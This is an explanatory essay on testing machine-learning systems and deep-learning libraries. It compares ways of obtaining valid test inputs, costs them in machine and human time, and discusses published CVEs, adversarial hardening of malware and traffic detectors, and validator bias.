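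A grammar for ordinary sentences accepts both "I like the movie" and "I do not like the movie". Tools such as ISLa add formulas that can require two numbers in a file to match, but nobody has a formula for whether an arbitrary review is favourable. A tester can guarantee correct labels only by restricting the language. For example, a template could combine "I" or "I do not" with "like", "love" or "enjoy" and one of four nouns, such as "the movie". A simple rule then labels each of the 24 resulting sentences negative if it contains "not" and positive otherwise. The rule fails once the template also allows "I do not like the movie, I love it".

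## Discarding, repairing or constructing, and what each costs

A sentence template guarantees correct labels but can produce only a few kinds of sentence. Other ways of obtaining valid inputs have different drawbacks, such as using more computing time or losing part of the mutation. Some generators discard whatever a validator rejects, as AEON does with altered sentences, while GRAphRef repairs damaged meshes. Dola and colleagues add validity to the search objective, so that the search moves towards valid images. Other generators construct inputs by mutating a representation that yields mostly valid outputs, such as DeepJanus's curves or MultiTest's simulated laser beams.

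### Machine time

The same formula applies to all four strategies:

valid tests per second = v ÷ t

Here v is the share of inputs that are valid, and t is the average time in seconds to generate, check and run one input. A slower method produces more valid tests per hour only if it increases v by a larger factor than it increases t. Because v can't exceed 1, it can increase by a factor of at most 1/v. If 80% of the inputs are already valid, a method that takes more than 1.25 times as long per input always produces fewer valid tests per hour.

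When Yang and colleagues ran AFL on MeshCNN, it spent 65% of its time on rejected meshes. Eliminating that time without adding any elsewhere would yield at most 1/0.35, or about 2.9, times as many valid tests. But repair takes time. If it made every mesh valid but doubled the time per valid mesh, the gain would shrink to about 1.4 times. If it tripled the time, AFL's original method would produce slightly more valid tests.

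Generators can differ much more in speed than in validity rate. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (Qin, Naziri and colleagues, 2025) compares two generators on operations from PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library. TitanFuzz has a language model write every test. FlashFuzz, the researchers' own tool, has a language model write one small program per operation, which converts random bytes from libFuzzer into arguments. With ten minutes per operation, TitanFuzz produced about 127,000 valid inputs in total and FlashFuzz produced 161 million, or 1,271 times as many. Almost all of this difference came from speed, because the validity rates were similar, at 61% for TitanFuzz and 66% for FlashFuzz.

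More valid tests don't necessarily find more bugs. On TensorFlow, FlashFuzz produced 909 times as many valid inputs as TitanFuzz, but the two reached similar amounts of code. FlashFuzz found 25 distinct crashes and TitanFuzz found 13, and only one crash was common to both. The formula works well for comparing two versions of one generator, but less well for comparing generators that produce different kinds of test.

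Adding validity to the search objective raises v but slows each step, so it is most worthwhile when valid inputs are rare, as Dola and colleagues found with their LeNet networks.

### Human time

Somebody also has to examine each reported failure. In the sentence tests of Huang and colleagues, 44% of the reported failures were false alarms. At that rate, 1,000 reports would include 440 false alarms, and examining them for five minutes each would waste about 37 hours.

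Five minutes may be optimistic for crashes in a library. Qin and colleagues spent 10 to 30 minutes on each potential bug, because they had to check whether it was new and turn raw bytes into a Python script that reproduced it. At that pace, 440 false alarms would take 73 to 220 hours.

If a share f of the reports are false alarms, the average cost of finding one real error is

cost per real error = (m + h) ÷ (1 − f)

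where m is the machine cost of producing one report and h is the human cost of examining it. Suppose a report takes ten seconds on a computer that costs $1 an hour, and five minutes of a developer's time at $60 an hour. Then m is about 0.3 cents and h is $5. With 44% false alarms, each real error costs about $8.93. Doubling the generator's speed would save less than a cent, but reducing the false alarms to 26.2%, as AEON did, lowers the cost to $6.78.

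At these prices, a filter can be worthwhile even if it discards many real errors. Suppose it keeps 280 of the 560 real errors and 40 of the 440 false alarms. People then examine 320 reports to find 280 errors, which takes 5.7 minutes per error instead of 8.9. The computer has to run twice as long to find the same number of errors, but the extra computing costs very little. However, the filter may always discard the same kinds of error, and running the generator for longer wouldn't recover those.

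### Learning what a library accepts

Validators for images and sentences need human labels, at least to check the validators' accuracy. A deep-learning library labels inputs automatically, because its operations raise an error when their arguments don't fit together. The February 2026 study *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning* used these errors to train a predictor of valid inputs for each of 183 PyTorch and TensorFlow operations. The researchers generated 10,000 inputs per operation, ran them and recorded which ones the library rejected. This took less than a minute per operation on average and, unlike HiL-TV, required no hand-labelling.

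The rules are also simpler than those for images, where no short list of numbers determines whether a photograph shows a cracked insulator. Most of the rules concern the sizes of arrays, so the predictors ignored the arrays' contents. For example, one TensorFlow operation returns the k largest numbers in each row, and its main rule is that a row must contain at least k numbers. The predictor for this operation made no mistakes on the test data.

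The researchers then added the predictors to ACETest, a generator that extracts constraints from a library's source code and solves them with Z3. With this change, ACETest ran only the inputs that the predictor predicted would pass. Each table cell gives the average without the predictor and then with it.

| Operations | Inputs that passed | Valid inputs per second |
|---|---|---|
| All 41 | 29.1%, 60.7% | 58.3, 42.0 |
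| 10 with an original pass rate of at least 40% | 83.1%, 90.9% | 197.7, 116.9 |
| 31 with a lower original pass rate | 11.8%, 51.0% | 13.4, 17.9 |

At the average pass rates, the number of library calls per valid input fell from about 3.4 to 1.6. But the average number of valid inputs per second also fell by 28%, because ACETest still had to generate every input that the predictor discarded, and some of those were valid. The whole decline came from the ten easier operations, for which the library would have rejected few inputs anyway.

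For one TensorFlow operation, which computes a gradient of the sigmoid function, the predictor raised the pass rate ninefold, from 4.7% to 43%, but only doubled the number of valid inputs per second, from 7.3 to 14.3. Without the predictor, ACETest generated 5,000 inputs in one second and ran them in 31 seconds, and 235 were valid. With it, ACETest ran only 332 inputs and finished in 10 seconds, and 143 were valid.

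These times imply that a valid input took roughly 46 milliseconds to run and a rejected one about 4, because the library stops as soon as a check fails. Counting calls therefore overstates the time saved. Speed also depended on classifying all 5,000 inputs in a single batch, which took 0.1 seconds. Classifying them one at a time would have taken 195 seconds.

Learning works badly when valid examples are very rare. PyTorch's operation for multiplying batches of matrices accepted only about four of the 10,000 training inputs, and its predictor was almost useless. The researchers also tried the method on inputs that had triggered 40 known bugs. They could train predictors for only 22 of the operations involved, and these accepted 16 of the 22 inputs, so they would have missed the other six bugs. The researchers call the effect on bug detection negligible, which seems fair only for operations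 with enough valid training data. Where at least 10% of the training inputs were valid, the predictors accepted 91% of the inputs that triggered bugs.

### Solving the constraints

If the rules for valid inputs are known, a generator can solve them to construct valid inputs instead of guessing and discarding invalid ones. Liu and colleagues did this for deep-learning compilers, which turn a trained network into efficient code for a particular processor. Each test input is an entire network, which the compiler rejects if the operations don't fit together. The tests need no labels, because the compiled network should give nearly the same output as the original.

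*NNSmith* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2022) relies on a person to write a specification for each operation, stating what the operation requires of its input arrays and how the size of its output depends on them. Of the 73 specifications, 59 needed no more than four lines of code. NNSmith then builds a network by adding random operations one at a time. Before adding each operation, it uses the constraint solver Z3 to check whether any choice of sizes would satisfy all the requirements so far, and it leaves the operation out if none would.

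Suppose the network so far produces a matrix with *a* rows and *b* columns, and NNSmith tries to multiply it by one with *c* rows and *d* columns. This requires *b* = *c*, and the result has *a* rows and *d* columns. If the next operation rearranges the result into a 3 by 4 matrix, then *a* × *d* must equal 12. Z3 can satisfy this with *a* = 1 and *d* = 12, so NNSmith keeps the operation. NNSmith doesn't fix the sizes until the network is complete, so later operations can still change them.

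Z3 tends to return values at the edge of what the rules allow. If a size only has to be at least 1, Z3 always returns 1, so the tests vary little. NNSmith therefore picks a random range for each size, such as 4 to 7 or 8 to 15, and adds a constraint that keeps the size within it. If the added constraints make the problem unsolvable, NNSmith drops a random half of them and tries again. Over four hours, this roughly doubled the number of distinct operation settings NNSmith tested.

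A network with matching sizes can still produce meaningless numbers, for example by taking the square root of −3. In networks of 20 operations, random values led to infinite or undefined results 56.8% of the time. Two correct programs may handle such results differently, so comparing them causes false alarms. NNSmith avoids this by adding validity to a search objective. For a square root, each input x contributes

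penalty = max(−x, 0)

An input of −3 has a penalty of 3, and an input of 2 has none. NNSmith follows the gradient to reduce the penalty until every operation gives an ordinary number. Building a network of ten operations took 83 milliseconds on average, and the search for suitable values took 3.5 milliseconds and succeeded 98% of the time. The search takes so little time that it is worth running even if it raises validity only slightly.

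NNSmith found 72 new bugs, and developers confirmed 58 of them. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared NNSmith with other strategies and with their own generator, Isra, in *Effective Random Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers*. That paper's bug counts come from a separate run in which each generator produced 300 networks for each of three compilers.

| Generator | Strategy | Seconds per 10,000 networks | Operations per network | Bugs found |
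|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random networks | discard whole networks | 9,012 | 2.9 | 13 |
| Random operations | discard single operations | 4,722 | 100.1 | 19 |
| Muffin | repair sizes that don't match | 25,848 | 10.4 | 23 |
| NNSmith | general solver | 881 | 16.4 | 32 |
| Isra | special-purpose solver | 320 | 100.9 | 33 |

Checking each operation as soon as the generator adds it works much better than checking only finished networks, because one invalid operation no longer means discarding the whole network. The time Muffin took is weak evidence about repair in general, since its designers built it to test libraries and Ren and colleagues had to adapt it.

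Isra chooses sizes in an order that never leaves a later choice without a solution, so it never has to backtrack. It took 112 seconds to build networks as large as NNSmith's, about an eighth of NNSmith's time. The two found almost the same number of bugs when they ran equally many tests, so Isra's main advantage in this comparison is speed. That advantage matters much less if people then spend 10 minutes or more on each potential bug.

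Someone has to write the rules for both tools. Naziri, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning*, automated this step in a tool named Centaur. A language model proposes rules for an operation, and Centaur discards every rule that a known valid input breaks. It then tries removing each remaining rule and keeps it only if the validity rate drops without it. Z3 solves the final set.

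Over 98% of Centaur's inputs were valid, and each took 8.9 milliseconds on average to generate. Preparation cost about 31 cents in language-model fees per PyTorch operation and required up to an hour of solving. Generating 400,000 inputs takes about as long, so the preparation is worthwhile only for long runs or if testers reuse the results. Centaur's validity rate on TensorFlow was far above ACETest's 58%, but the two tools did not differ significantly in how much code they reached on either library.

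### How each strategy skews the tests

Discarding invalid inputs leaves the relative frequencies of valid ones unchanged, so complex valid inputs remain rare if the generator seldom produces them. Large random networks rarely survive because each added operation is another chance of a mismatch. Ren and colleagues requested between 1 and 200 operations, with each number equally likely, but the randomly built networks that survived had 2.9 on average. These networks covered only 2% of the possible chains of three operations, compared with 90% for Isra.

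Repair piles inputs up near the edge of the valid set. Suppose a size must be at least 1, and a mutation picks a whole number from −9 to 10 at random. If the generator discards invalid values, each number from 1 to 10 makes up 10% of the inputs. If it repairs them by raising each to the nearest valid value, 1 makes up 55% of the inputs and every other number 5%. Extreme values often expose bugs, but a generator shouldn't produce the same one more than half the time.

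A repair can also undo the mutation. One of GRAphRef's mutations inserts a new corner on an edge, which leaves three corners in a straight line. The matching repair merges corners, which may restore the original mesh. In compiler tests, a repair can hide a bug. Liu and colleagues describe a crash in TVM, an open-source compiler, that occurs when a network adds arrays whose shapes differ in certain ways. An older generator, GraphFuzzer, cuts or pads arrays until their shapes match, and the added cutting operation prevents the crash.

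The effect of adding validity to the objective depends on how validity is scored. NNSmith's penalty is zero for every valid input, so the search stops as soon as it enters the valid set, often just inside the edge. Dola and colleagues' score keeps rising as an image becomes more typical, so it moves the search away from the edge and towards common images. A tester who wants unusual but valid inputs should therefore stop rewarding validity once the score passes the threshold.

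A generator can't construct inputs that its representation can't express. LEMON, another older generator, avoids mismatched sizes by using only operations that leave sizes unchanged. Liu and colleagues concluded that neither LEMON nor GraphFuzzer could have triggered 49 of the 72 bugs NNSmith found. Centaur's rule language can't express a rule that applies only when the caller supplies an optional argument.

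FlashFuzz's limits come from how it converts bytes. To choose among 12 data types, it divides a byte by 12 and uses the remainder, so every byte gives a legal type. By default, it chooses the number of dimensions and their lengths the same way, which allows at most three dimensions of up to 15 entries each. It reads at most 128 bytes and fills any missing entries with 1s. An array of 15 × 15 × 15 ordinary decimal numbers has 3,375 entries, but the bytes are enough for only about 28 of them, so more than 99% of the array is 1s.

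The validity rate doesn't reveal these gaps, and a narrower generator may even score higher. FlashFuzz gives its language model ready-made functions for creating varied arrays. When Qin and colleagues removed these functions, validity on a sample of PyTorch operations rose from 65% to 77%, but the tests reached only 1,140 code branches, down from 2,501, and found no crashes, down from two. Testers should therefore also count how often each size, operation or kind of object appears among the valid tests.

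### Matching the strategy to the data

Combining strategies can offset some of these weaknesses. MultiTest constructs realistic laser points and discards badly placed cars, while NNSmith solves for the sizes and searches for the values. The best combination depends largely on which kinds of validity a program can check with little computation.

| Data | Cheap to check | Needs people | Strategy that fits |
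|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle meshes | structure: areas and shared edges, with self-intersection slower to check | whether the object is recognisable and keeps its label | smooth movement for people and animals; local repair and rechecking for rigid objects |
| Point clouds of single objects | whether points lie on a given surface | whether the altered surface still shows the same object | move a mesh and pick points from it |
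| Laser scans of roads | whether a beam could reach each point, and most collisions | whether the scene is plausible, and a sample of the failures | simulate the beams, then discard bad placements |
| Handwritten digits | file format and smoothness of strokes | whether the digit is readable and unchanged | mutate curves, then check the failures by hand |
| Photographs | file format and the size of the change | whether the object is recognisable and keeps its label | edit real photographs, then discard with a validator trained on human labels |
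| Sentences | length, word overlap and some grammar | meaning and label | templates for narrow tasks; otherwise rewriting, filtering and checking samples of both accepted and rejected texts |
| Inputs for libraries and compilers | whatever the software itself rejects | whether a crash or a difference in output is a real bug | solve known rules; use a learned filter where few inputs pass but valid examples are available |

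## When invalid inputs are worth testing, and what failures on them show

Testers who discard or repair invalid inputs, or construct only valid ones, assume that invalid inputs aren't worth running. The usual argument has three premises: invalid inputs don't occur in use, a failure on one is meaningless because there is no right answer, and training a model to handle them doesn't improve it on real inputs. Each premise is true of only some systems.

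### Malformed files in deployed systems

Ordinary use produces invalid inputs. Nearly half of the 3D-printing models that Zhou and Jacobson examined intersect themselves, and in one roadside dataset missing laser returns make up almost a third of the points. People can also deliberately damage the files they upload.

*CVE-2026-22778*, a February 2026 entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a memory-address leak in vLLM, a program that runs large language models on a server. When someone sent an image that the image library couldn't read, the library raised an error, and vLLM returned the error message to the sender, including a memory address. Operating systems load programs at random places in memory to make attacks harder, and knowing that address reduced the number of possibilities an attacker had to try from 4 billion to about eight. Combined with a second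 flaw, in a decoder for JPEG 2000 images, the leak could let the attacker run code on the server. Version 0.14.1 fixed the leak.

The library correctly rejected the image. The mistake was in how the server reported the rejection, in code that valid images would never have reached.

Model files can be dangerous too. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes a bug in llama.cpp, another program that runs language models. While loading a model file, llama.cpp could reserve too little memory and then write at least 528 bytes past the end. The cause was an integer overflow, in which a result is too large for the program to store and wraps round to a small number. For example, a program that stores sizes in 32 bits can count up to 4,294,967,295. If a file specifies 1,073,741,825 entries of four bytes each, the true size is 4,294,967,300 bytes, but the program calculates 4. The developers had already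 fixed a similar overflow in the same function (NVD's *CVE-2025-53630*) but missed some places. After a fix, a tester should therefore keep mutating the file that caused the original crash.

Mesh readers have similar weaknesses. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-10229* describes a memory error that occurs when Assimp, a library that imports many 3D formats, reads the meshes in a specially made Half-Life 1 model. *CVE-2026-19968* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another in the function that reads the faces of a different game format. The published severity ratings are moderate and low, and a classifier that accepts only OBJ files might never run the affected code.

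All of these flaws are in ordinary code outside the learned model. A tester can run a loader on its own, without labels. The loader passes if it loads the file or returns an error, without crashing, writing outside its memory or revealing internal data. Only files that load need to go on to the network. When AFL spent time on meshes that MeshCNN rejected, it was in effect testing the file reader slowly.

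Even a loader test needs files with mostly valid structure, because most randomly damaged files fail the first checks. *SDLLMFuzz* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a language model writes files that follow the format, and the fuzzer AFL++ then mutates them. After a crash, the tool gives the language model the location of the failure to help it write better files. In 24 hours on Magma, a benchmark whose designers put real bugs back into open-source programs, the tool found more bugs than AFL++ alone.

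The learned model itself needs testing with hostile inputs if somebody can profit from its mistakes. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Gmail's malware detection depends partly on a single neural network, which an attacker could mislead by changing a few bytes of a file. Fairly simple defences made this considerably harder. For images, Riccio and Tonella consider tiny pixel changes more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, because such changes rarely occur naturally unless the camera malfunctions. Someone testing a factory camera that no outsider can reach could reasonably skip these changes.

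### Inputs that a system should refuse

An input with no correct label can still have a correct response. For example, an animal classifier should arguably refuse to label a photograph of a car. But the tester can only check this if the system is able to refuse. A classifier whose only outputs are the ten digits must label a picture of a shoe as a digit, which shows that it lacks a way to refuse, not that it reads digits poorly. The tester also needs a written rule for what the system must refuse, because people may disagree about less clear inputs, such as a badly smudged digit.

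A system that refuses everything would pass every test of whether it refuses invalid inputs, so the tester must also count refusals of valid inputs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming images are invalid, and the system refuses 90% of the invalid images and 5% of the valid ones. It refuses 90 invalid images and 495 valid ones, so about 85% of its refusals are mistakes.

Deep-learning libraries are easier to test in this way because their operations already check their arguments. A tester could use the predictors in *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning* to find missing checks, by running calls that a predictor classifies as invalid and looking for any that the library accepts. Many of these would be valid calls that the predictor misclassified, since its accuracy on new data is a little over 91%. The predictors were also trained on the library's own errors, so they would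 not reveal a check that the library always omits.

Networks rarely have such checks, and developers often improvise one from the classifier's output. The simplest version refuses an input if the highest probability for any class is below a threshold. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this confuses uncertainty about which class an input belongs to with uncertainty about whether it belongs to any of them. The system may refuse a real digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 because each class gets a probability of 0.5. It may also accept a car as a "dog" with a probability of 0.97, if the classifier was trained on cats and dogs and the car happens to share the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

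Another common method measures how far an input's features, the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, lie from those of the training images. For features f and a class with mean μ and covariance Σ, the distance is

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

and the system refuses the input if it is far from every class. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used this distance to detect dogs. It ranked a dog as more foreign than a valid image only 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The network had never needed to learn what separates cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

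Choosing the most useful features raised detection scores by more than ten percentage points on average in larger networks, but the features that worked best on one set of unfamiliar images worked worse on others. A tester should therefore try several kinds of invalid input, because a system that rejects images of textures may still accept images of unfamiliar animals.

A driving system can't simply refuse a whole laser scan, because it still has to control the car. In *FuzzSense*, Roberts, Teply and colleagues (2025) added false points to simulated scans before the scans reached Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. Points at the edge of the lane, about 30 m ahead, had no unsafe effect. When the points lay across the planned path, the car slowed down, and when they were close, it stopped and couldn't find another route. The researchers count this as a vulnerability because the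 software failed to filter out the points.

Whether stopping was wrong depends on the rest of the scan. FuzzSense chooses where to add points without looking at the existing ones, so the scan may still show road where a real object would have blocked the beams. The software could use that contradiction to discard the false points. If FuzzSense had also removed the road points, the scan would have matched a real obstacle, and stopping would have been correct. Roberts and colleagues ran one initial test in a simulator and present the result as a demonstration, not as a measurement of how often the software fails.

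### Training on unrealistic inputs

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested the third premise directly in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They trained models on correctly labeled, unrealistic inputs that took little compute to generate, then measured the models' accuracy against a slower attack that produces realistic inputs. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on the same number of realistic inputs.

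The text classifiers trained on misspelled words, such as "pKorly executed comedy", and then faced an attack that replaces words with synonyms. The second task was to detect traffic from botnets, networks of hijacked computers. Here the unrealistic inputs came from PGD, a standard attack that changes numbers freely. It broke rules that hold for any real traffic, such as

total bytes = connections × bytes per connection

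The realistic attack adjusted related numbers together. In the third task, detecting malicious Windows programs, the realistic attack changed actual program files and checked that they still worked. The table shows accuracy against the realistic attacks.

| Task | Ordinary training | Unrealistic inputs added | Realistic inputs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
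| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malicious programs | 76.3% | 75.4% to 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on the unrealistic inputs gave complete protection for botnets, between an eighth and a third of the possible gain for text, and almost nothing for malicious programs. The range in the last row covers three generators. One of them produced inputs that met all the known numerical constraints on program files and still didn't help, so meeting such constraints isn't enough to make an input useful for training.

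The botnet result is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the accuracies cover only botnet traffic, and a detector that flagged everything would also score 100%. Training on PGD's inputs barely changed how well the detector ranked botnet traffic above normal traffic. But a detector can rank traffic equally well and still flag more normal traffic at a fixed threshold.

Calling the text attacks "realistic" is also too generous. Chiang and Lee found that one of them, PWWS, mostly substitutes words that have the wrong sense. But misspelled reviews are common, and people can usually read them. The text experiment therefore mostly compares two kinds of change and provides little evidence about inputs that nobody could recognise.

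Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the different results by comparing the changes that the attacks made. Cosine similarity measures whether two changes point in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. The researchers also define

aggressiveness = (distance from the seed to the altered input) ÷ (distance from the seed to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class)

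| Task | Similarity of direction | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Malicious programs, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

The malware result fits this explanation, because the unrealistic changes were tiny and went in a different direction from the realistic ones. But direction and size don't explain why the protection was better for botnets than for text. The two text attacks were closely matched in both direction and size, but the protection was only partial. On two of the botnet collections, the protection was complete even though the unrealistic changes were only about a quarter as large as the realistic ones.

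The variety of the changes probably matters more. Both botnet attacks made their largest change to the same number, the bytes sent from port 443, so training on either attack could fix that weakness. The synonym attack could succeed in many ways. For positive film reviews, its examples were 72% more spread out in the network's internal representations than the misspelled ones, so the misspellings never reached many of the network's weaknesses.

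Later studies of security systems mostly agree with the malware result. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that training on either small numerical changes or changes that keep a program's structure didn't reliably protect against the other kind. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) suggests that the botnet result doesn't extend to all network traffic. Small changes to packets can cause large changes in the numbers a detector calculates from them, beyond the range that training on those numbers covers. In *REPLICANT* (2026), training on a more diverse set of realistic variants gave better protection against an unfamiliar attacker. It also made most detectors slightly better on later malware, though it reduced initial accuracy.

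The main reason to try unrealistic inputs is that they are much faster to generate. Each realistic program took about 45 seconds, while PGD generated an unrealistic one in 0.002 seconds, so 1,500 programs took about 19 hours instead of three seconds. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that using four times as many unrealistic inputs brought no further benefit for text or malware. They conclude that if a small number doesn't help, a large number won't either. So a short trial is enough, if the tester has some realistic inputs to measure the effect on.

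### Retraining on fog and blur

Weather and lighting effects resemble real conditions more closely than unrestricted pixel changes do. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya and colleagues applied fog, rain, blur and changes in brightness and contrast to test images, saved those that a network got wrong, and retrained the network on them. The results are averages over the seven coverage measures that guided the search.

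| Images | Saved failures | Accuracy on failures before | Accuracy on failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 163,327 | 2.7% | 89.4% |
| House numbers | 261,509 | 7.1% | 68.6% |
| Traffic signs | 190,984 | 1.1% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 923,289 | 0.4% | 85.4% |

The average gain was 77.53 percentage points. Accuracy on the original test images fell by only 0.37 points on average. It dropped two to three points for traffic signs and rose more than three for CIFAR-100.

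The gain is so large partly because the fuzzer saves only failures, so accuracy on the saved inputs starts close to zero. Suppose a network fails on 20% of all foggy and blurred images. If retraining corrects 80% of those failures and causes no new ones, accuracy on all such images rises from 80% to 96%, a gain of 16 points.

The images used to measure the gain were also similar to those used for retraining. The researchers retrained the network on failures from a search with one coverage measure and tested it on failures from searches with the others. No image was in both sets, but every search used the same mutations and drew on the same seeds. The network may have been trained on a foggy stop sign and then tested on the same sign in slightly thicker fog. Training on fog and testing on blur would be a harder test, and testing on photographs taken in real fog would be harder still.

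The small loss on the original images has a similar problem. The seeds were the test images that the network had classified correctly, which are the only ones on which it could lose accuracy. Retraining on altered copies of them, with the right labels, helps the network keep getting them right. For CIFAR-100, nearly all the seeds contributed failures when chosen in the researchers' preferred way.

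Accuracy on the original images fell by 42.77 points with an older method that used only about 10% of the CIFAR-100 seeds. Vekariya and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the seeds, which would agree with the malware studies. But the older method also gave the network far fewer altered test images to learn from, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Taking the seeds from the separate set of validation images the researchers already had would have avoided this.

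The fuzzer has no validator and no strict limit on how much the pixels may change. It relies on the choice of mutations to keep the images usable, and the researchers' published data include a validity report on a sample of the failures. In one failure, the network read a house number as a 5 although it is still clearly a 6. In other images, fog may hide the object completely. Retraining on those images teaches the network to name a sign that isn't visible, although refusing to classify it would be safer. The accuracy figure counts a guess as correct whenever it matches the seed's label.

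### Correcting a failure rate

False alarms also distort estimates of how robust a model is. Suppose a generator runs 10,000 tests and reports 1,000 failures, a failure rate of 10%. If 44% of the failures are false alarms, as in Huang and colleagues' study of sentences, only 560 are real errors. Removing the 440 false alarms from both the failures and the total gives

560 ÷ (10,000 − 440) = 5.9%

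This assumes that all 9,000 passing tests are valid. Testers seldom check the passes, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Invalid tests among the 9,000 passes | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 560 ÷ 9,560 | 5.9% |
| 900 (10%) | 560 ÷ 8,660 | 6.5% |
| 3,960 (44%) | 560 ÷ 5,600 | 10% |

If passing and failing inputs are equally likely to be invalid, removing the invalid ones doesn't change the failure rate. An accurate rate therefore requires checking a random sample of the passing inputs too.

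If an altered input is still recognisable, the tester can correct its label instead of removing the input. The 440 false alarms then become passes, and the failure rate is 560 ÷ 10,000, or 5.6%. Some passes may also become failures, if the mutation changed the correct label and the model kept its old answer. With 100 such cases, the rate would be 6.6%.

False alarms can reverse a comparison between two models, because a better model may correctly answer more of the inputs whose true label has changed, and each of those answers is counted as a failure. Suppose one model makes 300 real errors and causes 500 false alarms, while another makes 500 real errors and causes 200 false alarms. The better model then has 800 reported failures and the worse one has 700.

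### Real inputs that a strict validator removes

A strict validator can cause the opposite error by rejecting difficult inputs that really occur. Suppose a model receives 9,800 ordinary images, on which it is wrong 2% of the time, and 200 rare but genuine ones, on which it is wrong 40% of the time. It makes 196 + 80 = 276 errors, a rate of 2.8%. A validator that rejects 1% of the ordinary images and 70% of the rare ones leaves about 218 errors in 9,762 images, or 2.2%. The measured error rate falls although the model hasn't changed, and the results omit 56 of its 80 errors on rare images.

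This validator rejects only 2.4% of all the real images, so its overall error rate gives little indication that it rejects unusual ones more often. SelfOracle lets users choose a low overall rate, but unusual images, such as the readable digits on grey backgrounds, are still more likely to score badly and be rejected. Validators that use a classifier's uncertainty have the same weakness, because real inputs can be ambiguous.

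Fixed rules can also affect some groups more than others. In Zhou and Jacobson's collection of 3D-printing models, the share that are closed surfaces varies by design program, from 98% for OpenSCAD to 91% for SketchUp and 85% for TinkerCAD. A rule that every mesh must be closed would remove 2% of the OpenSCAD models and 15% of the TinkerCAD models. A program could then perform well in testing and still fail for many TinkerCAD users.

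A tester can find such gaps by running the validator on unaltered real data and comparing rejection rates across sources, weather conditions or writing styles. If one group has a much higher rate, people should look at its rejected inputs before discarding them. Keeping the rejected tests and reporting their results separately also helps, because a later change to the validator may reclassify some of them as valid.
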